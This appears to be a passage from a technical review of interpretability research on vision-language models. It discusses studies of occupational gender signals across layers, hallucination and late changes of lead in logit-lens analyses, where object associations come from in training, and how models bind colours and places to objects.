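When the researchers asked what the person was doing, Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B sometimes did, and it described 80 per cent of the delivery drivers as male. The researchers then asked each model to guess whether the person was male or female. The table gives the share of "female" answers for six of the occupations.

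| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 | Middle-layer LALS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Male |
| Florist | 66.0% | 15% | 17% | 12% | 18% | Female |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 67% | 65% | 42% | 53% | Female |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 12% | 12% | 3% | 8% | Female |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 60% | 53% | 27% | 47% | Female |
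| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 88% | 80% | 60% | 88% | Female |

The score for firefighters leaned male from the first layers to the end. For nurses and makeup artists, it leaned strongly female, then became somewhat less female before the output. Florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers had a moderate female score in the middle layers that collapsed near the output, in several cases ending slightly male. No occupation with a male score in the middle layers had a majority of female answers.

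The female scores peaked at about layers 12 to 16 in the two Qwen models and 14 to 23 in LLaVA and InternVL2.5. The late drop was strongest in InternVL2.5 and mildest in LLaVA, where scores shrank towards zero without becoming male. The peak's location is a little uncertain. The curves averaged over models place it at 70 to 80 per cent of the depth for nurses and makeup artists, but layer 16 of Qwen2-VL-7B's 28 layers is only 57 per cent of the way through.

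The base version of Qwen2-VL-7B had a similar but milder drop, so instruction tuning did not create the pattern. The pattern also did not appear with text alone. When Qwen2-VL-7B received only the name of an occupation such as "nurse", the female signal grew towards the output.

These curves appear to match the second half of the hypothesis, but LALS places male and female at opposite ends of one scale. A picture that strongly activates both gets the same score as one that activates neither. A fall from 0.4 to zero might mean that the female signal weakened, or that the male signal rose to match an unchanged female one. So the study cannot show that the two were active together, and its measurement does not justify the word "suppress" in its title.

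The late layers could also be described more simply as a shift of every picture's score towards male, which would make male scores grow and female scores shrink, as the curves show. The hub neighbours that Krojer and colleagues later found in LatentLens could cause such a shift if a few male words became the nearest match for most visual tokens. The shift would also appear in the scores of pictures without people, but the paper gives only one average for ten such pictures, 0.001, and no scores for each layer.

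The setting may also affect the score. The empty scenes were a kitchen and a construction site, so we know little about the score for an empty classroom or flower shop. Clothing does affect it. In Qwen2-VL-7B, pink scrubs more than doubled a nurse's female score compared with blue ones, and a pink hat roughly halved a construction worker's male score.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested whether the signal affects the answer by removing a gender direction from every visual token at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL-7B. This direction is the difference between the average vectors for female and male words. With 20 pictures per occupation, the share of "female" answers fell from 65 to 30 per cent for nurses, from 60 to 40 for preschool teachers and from 50 to 40 for librarians. It also fell from 45 to 30 per cent for pilots, an occupation that did not lean female internally. Removing a male lean should,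 if anything, have made "female" answers more likely, so the intervention may also have reduced them for some other reason.

Adding a female direction at the middle layers of Qwen2-VL-7B gave a clearer result. For three occupations with female scores but mostly male answers, it raised "female" answers from about 22 to 100 per cent. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect. The middle-layer signal can therefore change the answer, at least when it is much stronger than in ordinary pictures.

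It's less clear whether the late drop affects the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that in LLaVA, information from the image has largely moved to the question's tokens before the last layers. If other models work similarly, a weaker female score at the image positions may come too late to matter. Adding the female direction in the late layers left the answers unchanged, which fits this explanation. However, hidden state vectors in those layers are several times longer than in earlier ones, so adding the same vector changes them proportionally less.

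### Changes of lead near the output

Other researchers have followed candidate words at the position that produces the next word, where words with real content seem to peak close to the output. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 photographs and asked GPT-4o to list words describing visible things that the captions mentioned, visible things that they omitted, and things that they invented. They used the logit lens to rank each word among LLaVA's 32,000 vocabulary entries at every layer and every step of the caption.

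On average, these words ranked highest in the second-to-last layer, and words such as "a" and "this" moved ahead of them in the last layer. Li and colleagues call this early excitation, although the peak comes only one layer before the last. The logit lens works less well in earlier layers, so it might also have missed an earlier peak.

The averaging also makes the final drop hard to interpret. At many steps in a caption, the next word should be one like "a" or "of". If the last layer determines the grammar, "surfboard" will lose rank at those steps even if the surfboard concept is unchanged.

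Words for visible things that the caption omitted ranked around 5,000th, well above the middle of the vocabulary, which suggests they remained somewhat active. Testing for co-activation would also require ranks for unrelated absent objects, which the study doesn't report. The layer where meaningful words peak isn't the best one for identifying which objects are in the image. Li and colleagues mixed word scores from earlier layers into the final scores with a weight of 0.3. When they used only the second-to-last layer, 62.0 per cent of captions contained an invented object, compared with 42.8 per cent when they averaged the five layers before the last.

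A word can also win without ever being the strongest candidate in any one layer's contribution. Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs*, call this "subdominant accumulation to dominant". Suppose "black" receives 5 points from one layer and none from the next three, while "red" receives 2 points from each of the four. If other words get 3 points in the last three layers, "red" never comes first in a layer, but its total of 8 beats the 5 for "black". (The numbers are invented.)

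Their main example is a black apple. In LLaVA-1.5, the correct word "black" ranked first in the running total from about layer 17 until the last two layers, where "red" replaced it. The researchers also applied the logit lens separately to what attention and the feed-forward network added at each layer, and "red" never ranked first in either.

This seems to contradict the hypothesis, because the concept that led through the middle layers didn't stay ahead. The change was also abrupt, which doesn't look much like gradual accumulation. Lyu and colleagues support the pattern with selected examples. They note that words often change in the last two layers even when the answer is correct. A late change of lead is therefore a poor sign of an error by itself.

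Their correction method tests this more broadly by replacing any word that never ranked first in an attention or feed-forward contribution with the word that ranked first most often across the layers. In LLaVA-1.5 captions of up to 128 tokens, this lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 55.1 to 33.6 per cent, while the captions mentioned almost as many real objects as before. When the method also accepted words that ranked first only in the running total, the share was 44.2 per cent. We'd expect this higher figure if some invented words lead only after their contributions are added up, but it doesn't show whether those words were associated with the picture.

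Text-only models can also move from a better interpretation to a worse one. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, a prompt in which "river" settles the meaning of "bank". They used the logit lens to list the strongest concepts at the answer position after each layer. Earlier lists contained words related to rivers, later ones contained words related to finance, and the model gave the financial answer.

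This result shows only that one group of concepts replaced another, not that several meanings were active together early on and one later dominated. Bhatia and colleagues also chose a list length that would include both the right and the wrong answer, so finding both in a list is not evidence that they were active together.

### What a question amplifies

A question can change the balance between concepts in the visual tokens, provided it comes before the image. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) tested this order in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on simple images of coloured shapes.

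They gave each colour and shape its own difference-of-means vector, computed from 1,000 images without any text. They then used each vector to measure how strongly an object's visual tokens encoded that attribute. Because the vectors are separate, two attributes of one object can score highly at the same time, which is not possible for male and female in LALS.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the instruction "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" raised the score for an object's shape more than the score for its colour, compared with a neutral description. An instruction to focus on colour had the opposite effect. The model also amplified attributes that the prompt didn't mention. When the prompt asked what was to the left of a blue square, scores for the colour and shape of the object on the left rose in the late layers. Scores for colours and shapes absent from the image changed little.

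Several layers before this amplification began, a linear probe could identify which object the question referred to. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that the middle layers mark the relevant object and the later layers strengthen its attributes.

For their causal test, they froze the hidden states of the object in question from a chosen layer onwards, so that later layers could not change them. They measured the model's confidence as

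$$\text{gap} = s(\text{colour of the object in question}) - s(\text{colour of the other object})$$

The gap shrank regardless of the layer at which freezing began, even in the last layers. Late changes to the visual tokens therefore probably still matter, at least in this model and with the question first. However, freezing blocks every later change at those positions, so the missing amplification may not be the only cause of the loss of confidence.

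In a second, more specific intervention, Song and colleagues added colour or shape vectors to one object at layers 20, 22 and 24. Adding the vector to the object in question changed the gap much more than adding it to the other object. The late-layer attributes can therefore influence the answer, and the effect depends on which object carries them.

Of these experiments, this one has the best evidence that later layers strengthen one concept relative to another. But a red square is both red and square, so the two attributes are not rival interpretations, and neither is an association with something missing from the image. The question also didn't make either attribute clearly dominant. In images of single objects, asking about colour made Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal representations of same-coloured objects more similar, but the similarities between objects still followed shape more closely than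 colour.

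## Where do the associations come from?

If a photograph of an empty beach activates "surfboard" in a vision-language model, one or more of the model's components may have learned the association during training. The vision encoder may have learned it from photographs that show beaches and surfboards together. The projector may have learned to map beaches and surfboards to similar visual tokens. The language model may have learned the association from text before it processed any images. These sources are hard to separate because surfboards are common on real beaches, so they are also common in photographs of beaches and sentences about them.

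### Frequent companions

A model trained to predict captions can lower its average error by learning which objects usually appear together. Suppose 80 per cent of the training photographs with a dining table also show a chair, so the odds of a chair are 4 to 1 before the model uses any other evidence. If *e* is the visual evidence from the area around the table, then by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{P(\text{chair} \mid \text{table}, e)}{P(\text{no chair} \mid \text{table}, e)} = \frac{P(e \mid \text{chair}, \text{table})}{P(e \mid \text{no chair}, \text{table})} \times \frac{P(\text{chair} \mid \text{table})}{P(\text{no chair} \mid \text{table})}$$

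Even if *e* is twice as likely when there is no chair, the odds are still 2 to 1 in favour of a chair. (The numbers are invented.) Good training should therefore produce some association. This helps on photographs like those in the training set, but misleads the model when a table has no chairs and the visual evidence is weak. *Causal-HalBench*, a benchmark that uses counterfactual images, is based on the idea that such associations are the main cause of object hallucination.

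### Clusters after the projector

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-LLaVA*, looked for where in LLaVA the representations of objects that often appear together become similar. They averaged the visual representations of each kind of object and plotted the averages with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions along which the data vary most. In each plot they marked "dining table" and the ten objects that most often appear with it in the training data.

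These objects were scattered at the output of the frozen CLIP encoder but formed a tight cluster around "dining table" after the projector. The cluster persisted through the early layers of a 40-layer language model, loosened by layer 30 and was visible again at layer 40. "Car" and its companions showed a similar pattern. If these clusters reflect associations, the associations are already strong when the visual tokens enter the language model and weaken temporarily in later layers.

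The evidence comes only from looking at plots, though, and covers just two objects in detail. Hu and colleagues do not report distances between objects or a correlation with how often they appear together. A PCA plot leaves out most directions, so objects that look scattered at CLIP's output could still be close in some of the directions not shown.

It's also unclear whether the projector learned the clusters from the images. It is trained to produce visual tokens that the language model can use, and the language model may already represent tables, chairs and cups as related. Hu and colleagues found similar clusters in the model's text representations, in layers 0 to 10 and again near the output. The projector may therefore have reproduced relations that the language model learned from text. To test this, researchers could keep the language model frozen and train one projector on ordinary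 photographs and another on photographs in which tables never appear with chairs.

### An attempt to remove the clusters

Hu and colleagues treat the accompanying objects as a confounder, a common cause that creates a misleading correlation. If *X* is the visual evidence for a table, *Y* the word "table" and *z* an accompanying object, ordinary training estimates

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\, P(z \mid X)$$

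They want to replace it with

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\, P(z)$$

The second formula weights each companion by how often it appears in all photographs, with or without a table. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model outputs "table" with probability 0.9 when a chair is present and 0.5 when it is absent, and that chairs appear in 80 per cent of table photographs but only 10 per cent of all photographs. The first formula gives 0.82 and the second 0.54. The difference is the part of the model's apparent ability to recognise tables that comes from chairs.

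Computing this sum during training would be too slow, so they approximate it. They store an average vector for each object category in a dictionary *D*, estimated from 5,000 training examples, and add a second term to the projector's output:

$$\text{new projector}(f) = \text{projector}(f) + \text{softmax}\left(\frac{f\,(D W_k)^{\top}}{\sqrt{\sigma}}\right) D W_v W_o$$

Here *f* is the encoder's output, σ is the vector length and the *W* matrices are learned. A similar module in the language model's last layer uses one dictionary for images and another for text.

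This approximation weakens the causal argument. The adjustment requires weights *P(z)* that are the same for every image, whereas the softmax computes new weights from each image. Hu and colleagues chose image-dependent weights deliberately, because fixed weights would add the same vector every time. But the module can then learn to use the correlations it is meant to remove, so whether it helps can only be judged from the results.

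| Model | Captions with an invented object | Change in POPE, random set | Change in POPE, adversarial set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA, 7B | 33.0% → 30.9% | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| LLaVA, 13B | 30.3% → 28.2% | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 52.1% → 51.4% | +0.8 | +0.3 |

The captions also mentioned slightly more of the real objects. On MME, a broader test of perception, the 13B model's score rose by 22.6 per cent, but LLaVA-1.5's rose by less than 1 per cent.

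These results don't fit the proposed explanation very well. POPE's adversarial questions ask about absent objects that usually accompany the ones in the picture, so a method that breaks such links should help most on those questions, but it helped least on them in all three models. In the new plots, "dining table" was fully separated from the objects associated with it by layer 40, yet most of the hallucinated objects remained. The clusters may contribute to hallucination, but they are unlikely to be its main cause in these models.

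Testing the modules separately on the 7B model gave some support for the projector's role. With the projector module alone, 31.9 per cent of captions contained an invented object, compared with 32.7 per cent with the last-layer module alone. Comparing them with an equally large module that uses a random dictionary would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra parameters.

### Withholding the word "animal"

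Researchers can isolate relations learned from text by keeping them out of the visual training. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) did this for broader categories, such as "bird" for a crow, in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*. They connected a frozen DINOv2 encoder, which had never processed text, to a frozen Qwen3 language model and trained only the projector between them.

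The training questions took the form "Is there a crow in this image?" They covered 1,216 specific kinds of object, grouped under 53 broader categories such as "animal", "tool" and "vegetable". The researchers then withheld increasing numbers of the questions about broader categories. In one version, they removed between 10 and 100 per cent of the links between objects and categories at random, so a model might train on "bird" for crows but not for parrots. In the other, they removed whole categories, from 10 up to all 53. At the extreme, the projector trained on pictures of crows and parrots without any questions about birds or animals.

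Even when training had included none of the broader categories, the models identified them in new photographs better than chance. The link between a specific name, such as "crow", and its broader category, "bird", must therefore have come from the language model. A control supports this conclusion. Under the same conditions, models with randomly initialised language models learned the specific names well but were close to chance on the broader categories. Replacing DINOv2, which was trained without text, with SigLIP, which did learn from text, made no significant difference.

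The language model could be applying a simple rule, "if crow, then bird", in which case the appearance of the things labelled "crow" shouldn't matter. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving the training images false labels. One version shuffled labels within a category, so that pictures of penguins were labelled "crow" and pictures of eagles were labelled "cardinal". Another shuffled them across categories, so that "crow" meant kayaks and "cardinal" meant hummus. The words for birds stayed the same, but they no longer referred to things that look alike. The average cosine similarity between images in the same category fell from 0.27 to 0.12.

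With Qwen3-8B, the largest model they tested, and every broader category withheld, the scores were:

| Labels during training | Macro F1 on withheld categories |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Shuffled within categories | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across categories | 50.0 |
| Baseline: always the more common answer | 39.2 |

Macro F1 averages the scores for "yes" and "no", so random guessing would score roughly 50 on these questions. Shuffling across categories therefore left the model almost unable to identify the broader categories, while shuffling within them did not reduce its performance.

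The projector offers a plausible explanation. When the things labelled with bird names look alike, the projector can map them all to one region of the language model's input space, and the language model can treat anything in that region as a bird. When they look different, as kayaks, hummus and bandages do, the projector has to learn a separate mapping for each. These mappings may be enough to answer questions about the specific names without producing visual tokens that resemble the word "crow" more broadly.

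The researchers also exchanged the labels of whole categories, for example by giving bird names to school supplies. The things labelled as birds still looked fairly alike. The model scored 51.5 on withheld categories, compared with 57.5 when trained with correct labels on the same reduced data, and the difference was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues count both scores as above chance because always giving the more common answer would score 34.7. But coin tosses would also score about 51.5, so this is weak evidence that the model had transferred "bird" to school supplies.

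Across the 53 categories, visual similarity among members predicted how well the vision-language model identified a category, but the language model's score on text-only questions about that category did not. A vision-language model may therefore be able to use an association learned from text only when the projector can map the relevant images consistently.

The result may not extend to objects that share a scene, such as a beach and a surfboard, because they don't look alike as a crow and a parrot do. Researchers could test this with the same design by training a projector on photographs and questions that never pair beaches with surfboards, then measuring the "surfboard" signal on empty beaches. If it were higher than on empty car parks, text would be the likely source. Xu and colleagues tried to extend their experiment to spatial relations, such as "above" and "below", but the models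 failed to learn the relations they were trained on.

### How visual training changes the use of categories

Many vision-language models also update the language model during visual training, which could change the relations it has already learned. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) uses text alone to compare seven language models with the vision-language models built from them.

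The main test describes a scene in words and then asks about a broader category. If the description mentions a dog, the question might be whether there are any mammals. Each question comes with four others that replace the category with a wrong one, and a model gets credit only if it answers all five correctly. The vision-language model did better in six of the seven pairs, but LLaVA-1.5 did not outperform Vicuna.

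The scenes came from GQA, a set of photographs and questions that some of the models might have trained on. When Qin and colleagues removed the scene descriptions, most vision-language models scored close to chance, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. Another dataset tests whether a model extends a made-up property of a category to its members. On that dataset, the vision-language model did substantially better in five of the seven pairs.

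To test whether visual training had taught the models more about which things belong to which category, the researchers asked them questions such as "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" In most pairs, the two models gave similar results. The researchers also compared the similarities between each model's output word vectors. Within each pair, the two sets of similarities correlated at 0.95 or higher, and both matched the WordNet hierarchy about equally well (correlations of 0.38 to 0.43). The input vectors showed no sign that visual training had moved words closer to their broader categories.

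Qin and colleagues conclude that visual training mainly improves how a model uses knowledge it already has. At many layers, the similarity between "dog" in the description and "mammal" in the question predicted a correct answer better in Qwen2.5-VL-7B than in the text-only model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's final hidden states also separated questions with a correct category from questions with a wrong one more clearly than the text-only model's did. These findings are correlational. The word-vector comparisons cover only the input and output of the network, so visual training may have changed relations in the layers between.

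The improvement may not come from the images either, because visual training also includes a lot of additional text, such as captions, questions and answers. Qin and colleagues suggest training the original language models on that text without the images, which would show how much the images contribute.

They did find that Qwen2.5-VL-7B was more accurate on categories whose members look alike (slope 0.52, standard error 0.19). The text-only model's slope was not significantly different from zero (0.23, standard error 0.17), but that doesn't establish that the two slopes differ. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect of visual similarity, which makes this one more believable, though both studies measured visual similarity using photographs from the same collection.

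Models can learn taxonomic relations from text alone, and visual training seems to leave most of them intact. Relations between objects in the same scene could still depend much more on images.

### Searching for unexpected associations

All these experiments begin with a relation the researchers chose, so they would miss associations nobody thought to test. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such associations in CLIP and similar models, which rank images by how well they match a piece of text.

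Suppose the text is "person" and the collection contains only photographs of people. A captioning model describes every photograph, and a language model extracts the objects, settings and other attributes from the captions. After merging terms with the same meaning, SPELUNKA compares how often each attribute *a* occurs in the *k* highest-ranked photographs and in the whole collection:

$$\Delta(a) = p_{\text{top-}k}(a) - p_{\text{all}}(a)$$

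If smiling is mentioned for 30 per cent of all photographs but 45 per cent of the highest-ranked ones, Δ is 15 percentage points. The method resamples the data 1,000 times and reports the attribute if the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero. In most of their analyses, Parent and colleagues also required a difference of at least 5 points.

The captioning model makes mistakes, so they worked out how those mistakes affect Δ. If it mentions an attribute in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't, the expected result is

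$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 14. The measured difference has the correct sign whenever α exceeds β. Both claims assume that the captioning model's error rates are the same for the highest-ranked images as for the rest. If the model detects smiles more reliably in the clear, frontal portraits that CLIP ranks highly, a difference could appear where none exists.

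For the query "person", the model AIMv2 ranked photographs of Asian women, Asian men and smiling people disproportionately high, with differences of 18.7, 16.9 and 12.3 points. Parent and colleagues then retested 15 significant differences from several models on a second collection of faces, and 14 were in the same direction as before.

They also converted a random half of a set of television photographs to black and white and searched for "expensive" with CLIP. None of the top 20 results was black and white. After they removed the black-and-white direction from the query's vector, black-and-white photographs appeared about as often as in the whole collection. This is good evidence that the ranking depended on colour, because they had assigned colour at random.

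For a broader evaluation, they took the 16 attributes with the largest differences and measured each image's CLIP similarity to them. A classifier used these similarities to predict which images would rank in the top 5 per cent for the original query. Its average AUROC over six queries was 0.93 (guessing gives 0.5). Two older methods also worked for all six queries, and the better one averaged about 0.79.

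"Ring" and "necklace" should help predict which images match "jewelry", so a high AUROC does not mean that the attributes are spurious. The classifier's inputs also come from the same CLIP model that produced the ranking, so 16 ordinary words might predict that ranking fairly well. A comparison with randomly chosen words would show how much the choice of attributes matters.

SPELUNKA cannot trace an association to its source, but comparing models on the same photographs narrows the possibilities. Smiling people were over-represented by 12.3 points in AIMv2's results for "person" and under-represented by 8.7 points in those of a CLIP model trained on the LAION-2B collection. The photographs and the query were identical, so the difference must come from the models. It may reflect their training data, but the models also differ in architecture and training method. Only training the same model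 on different data would separate these causes. The CLIP model's result changed direction on the second collection of faces, so its association with smiling may also depend on the photographs.

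## How does a model attach features to the right object?

When CLIP is given a photograph of a lemon beside an eggplant and has to choose a colour for each, it picks "purple" for the lemon and "yellow" for the eggplant. Both colours are in the picture, so this is a failure of binding. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) named this pattern concept association bias.

In one experiment, CLIP chose between five captions of the form "In this picture, the color of the lemon is purple". With one fruit or vegetable in the picture, it chose the right colour 92.9 per cent of the time. On 494 pictures with two side by side, it chose the right colour 1.1 per cent of the time, far below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and the other object's colour 93.2 per cent of the time.

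CLIP compares one vector for the whole picture with one for the whole caption. If a picture shows a lemon and an eggplant, the word "lemon" already accounts for most of the yellow, so adding "yellow" to the caption improves the match very little, whereas adding "purple" accounts for part of the eggplant. This explanation depends on the objects having typical colours, so Yamada and colleagues tested CLIP on generated images of fruit and vegetables in atypical colours. CLIP then chose the right colour 43.6 per cent of the time and the other object's colour 51.7 per cent of the time. It seems to have hardly any usable information about which colour belongs to which object, and typical colours bias it towards the wrong one.

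They summarised the bias in a score from 0 to 1:

$$\text{CAB} = \frac{\text{share naming the other object's colour} - \text{share naming the right colour} + 1}{2}$$

| Model | Right colour | Other object's colour | CAB score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 1.1% | 93.2% | 0.961 |
| BLIP-2 with the FlanT5 language model | 60.4% | 37.7% | 0.386 |
| OFA | 85.5% | 7.8% | 0.111 |
| CLIP with an added transformer | 35.2% | 9.4% | 0.371 |

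OFA learned only by predicting the next token in a sequence, and Yamada and colleagues suspect that CLIP's matching objective causes the bias. But OFA also differs from CLIP in design and training data. The last row of the table shows that the score can fall even when accuracy gets worse. The added transformer, trained on questions about photographs, lowered the score mainly because more than half of the answers now named a colour that neither object had. Its accuracy on the wrongly coloured objects was only 21.6 per cent, half that of the original CLIP. The transformer had probably learned the typical colours better without learning to bind colours to objects. The score is still in use, for example in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), which applies it to image generators used as classifiers.

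Later studies found related errors. According to *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025), when either the object or the background is colourless, CLIP tends to name the colour of the other. A strong bias towards any visible colour may therefore contribute to the lemon error. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) describes a yellow eggplant that CLIP confuses with a lemon. The picture has no other object to borrow a colour from, so that error comes from association alone. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) presents a dataset for training hallucination detectors that includes borrowed attributes, such as a "glass shelf" in a picture with a glass window.

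These studies mostly describe errors in the output. More recent work has looked for the mechanism by which a VLM gets the binding right.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that text-only language models mark things that belong together with a shared label, which they called a binding ID. *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* (Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi, 2025) tested this idea in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Each picture contained two objects, such as a green sphere and a red cube. The accompanying text stated that the green object contained item P and the red object contained item I. To answer a question about what the sphere contained, the model had to connect the sphere in the picture with "green object" in the text, and "green object" with P.

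If binding IDs exist, the hidden state for object *k* is the sum of a part for its content and a part for its label:

$$Z_{O_k} = f_O(O_k) + b_O(k)$$

The label *b* should be the same whatever the object is. Saravanan and colleagues replaced the sphere's hidden states with those of a cone from another picture. The model then connected the cone with item P, although the cone's colour did not match the text.

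They also estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging how an object's hidden state differs when it is in the first slot rather than the second. Adding this vector to one object's hidden state and subtracting it from the other's should swap their labels.

| Hidden states changed | Accuracy, first object | Accuracy, second object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Objects | 0% | 5% |
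| Items | 5% | 0% |
| Objects and items | 100% | 95% |

Accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave the other object's item. Damage to the hidden states would have pushed accuracy towards 50 per cent, because there were only two items to choose from. Exchanging both sets of labels restored the original pairing, and random vectors of the same length had no effect.

The experiment shows that a label exists, but the label could encode where the object is. The objects always appeared in the same two places, so the vector for exchanging labels also exchanges "left" and "right". Saravanan and colleagues did change the position coordinates that the language model uses in attention, and the answers stayed correct. However, the vision encoder may already have written each object's place into its visual tokens, and changing the coordinates would not remove that information. Also, when the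 visual tokens come before the text, as they normally do, their labels can't depend on the text.

### Place as an index

In *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) concluded that VLMs do use place as the label. They call these labels position IDs and studied them in seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. In their main task, the model has to complete a sentence about a picture with the object not yet mentioned. For example, the picture might show an orange triangle and a purple one, with the prompt "There is an orange triangle and a".

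It does this in three stages. At the words "orange triangle", some attention heads retrieve that object's place. At the last position, others select the place of the remaining object, and a third group uses that place to retrieve the object's colour and shape. In Qwen2-VL, the stages follow one another through the layers:

| Stage | Layers where the information is strongest | Layers with most of the attention heads |
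| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieve the place of the object mentioned | 14–17 | 12–16 |
| Select the place of the object to name next | 18–21 | 18–19 |
| Retrieve that object's features | 23–26 | 20–27 |

To identify the first group of heads, Assouel and colleagues ran the same prompt on a picture with the two objects swapped, then copied the heads' output at the words "orange triangle" into the original run. Both pictures contained the same objects, so output that encoded only colour and shape should not have changed the answer. Output that encoded place should have made the model treat the orange triangle's place as the one still to be described, and repeat "orange triangle". They classed the heads that shifted the answer in this direction as retrieving place.

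The researchers then edited the position IDs in computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals. With the best settings found in a search, the edit switched the answer to the other animal more than 79 per cent of the time for every model and each of the three groups of heads. In the Qwen models, the position IDs mostly encoded an object's place relative to the other objects. This tendency was weaker in the LLaVA models.

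At layers 18 to 21 of Qwen2-VL, the last position mainly encodes which place to read from, and the colour arrives afterwards. This matters for the dominance hypothesis because retrieving the feature could make a word's score rise steeply in the late layers without any earlier competition at that position. The duck-rabbit scores in LLaVA-1.5 also rose late, while attention was bringing in information from the image.

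### Two sources of spatial information

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found that the place labels originate in both the vision encoder and the language model, and tested which source matters more. They used pictures of three objects in a row or column and questions such as "What colour is the square to the left of the green one?"

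Linear probes on the visual tokens entering the language model identified an object's place in the order almost perfectly. The researchers trained the probes only on the objects' own tokens, but the probes predicted the same place from the background tokens above and below each object, because the encoder had spread the information over whole vertical strips of the picture.

To test whether Qwen2-VL-7B uses these strips, Cui and colleagues swapped the left and right strips for strips from a second picture, chosen so that the colours stayed where they were and only the information about order changed. The model's answer switched to the square on the other side. This worked on the visual tokens at the input and at every layer up to about layer 24. Swapping only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer.

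They then removed the encoder's information about order by replacing each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. Accuracy on coloured squares fell from 100 to 60 per cent, where guessing would score 33. Exchanging the squares' tokens now switched the answer, but only at layers 11 to 20. The language model had evidently built its own, weaker record of the order in its middle layers.

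Assouel and colleagues had located position IDs within the objects' own patches, which seems to conflict with the strip results. But they edited the attention keys by twice the estimated difference, and a strong edit to the object may outweigh what the background still encodes. Their question also named the object by its shape and didn't ask about direction.

The encoder is not the stronger source in every model. In Pixtral-12B, exchanging the strips changed the answer only at layers 8 to 17, so the language model appears to construct the order itself. Cui and colleagues suggest that this explains why Pixtral answered only 55 per cent of the questions about coloured squares correctly. But it answered 90 per cent of two-choice spatial questions about real photographs correctly, so the question format may have caused some of its errors.

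For photographs, Cui and colleagues strengthened the encoder's signal by adding the probe directions to all the visual tokens. This corrected 54.5 per cent of Qwen2-VL-2B's failures and 40.2 per cent of Gemma 3 4B's, compared with 13.1 and 9.6 per cent for random directions. These figures are upper bounds because the researchers chose the strength for each photograph after seeing which one worked. When they chose one strength in advance and tested it on new failures, it corrected 32 per cent of Qwen's left–right errors (16 per cent with random directions) and 22 per cent of Gemma's (17 per cent). The evidence from photographs is therefore fairly good for Qwen and weak for Gemma's left–right errors.

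### From position to content

Training on images can also change how a language model binds words. In *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0 per cent on a text-only retrieval task, while Qwen3-8B, the language model it was built from, scored 62.6 per cent. A typical question lists many statements, such as "Orange is liked by John" and "John lives in Mumbai", then asks where the person who likes oranges lives.

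Averaged over many list lengths, the scores were lower, at 63.5 and 48.2 per cent, but the gap was similar. The gap was about 5 points for Qwen2.5 and almost zero for Qwen2. All these models scored above 93 per cent on an easier version of the task, with only one step from the question to the answer.

Buzeta and colleagues attribute the improvement to a different binding strategy. Suppose the text lists "red circle, green triangle" and the question asks about the red shape. A model using a positional strategy records that red came first and retrieves the first shape. With a symbolic strategy, it looks for "red" and retrieves the shape attached to it, wherever it is in the list. Assouel and colleagues use "symbolic" in the opposite sense, applying it to position IDs because these are independent of content.

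Buzeta and colleagues studied the change under controlled conditions by training a small 12-layer transformer on text lists of up to eight objects. Its accuracy on longer lists averaged 37.2 per cent. They continued training with pictures in place of the lists and then reintroduced text, still with no more than eight objects. Accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5 per cent.

Patching hidden states between pairs of inputs for which the positional and symbolic strategies predict different answers tested which strategy each model used. In the last layer, the text-only model was almost entirely positional, while the image-trained model was mostly symbolic. In the Qwen pairs, the ratio of symbolic to positional effects also rose after visual training, from 1.819 to 2.463 for Qwen3 and by much less for the two older generations.

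Pictures take up many tokens, so the small model might have improved simply because its inputs were longer. Inserting meaningless tokens into the text raised the text-only model's accuracy to 57.5 per cent, which accounts for much of the gain but not all of it. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that pictures discourage the positional strategy because an object can appear anywhere in them. They did not test this, for example by training on pictures that always show the objects in the same order. The released Qwen pairs are weaker evidence about the effect of images, since visual training also involves a lot of new text.

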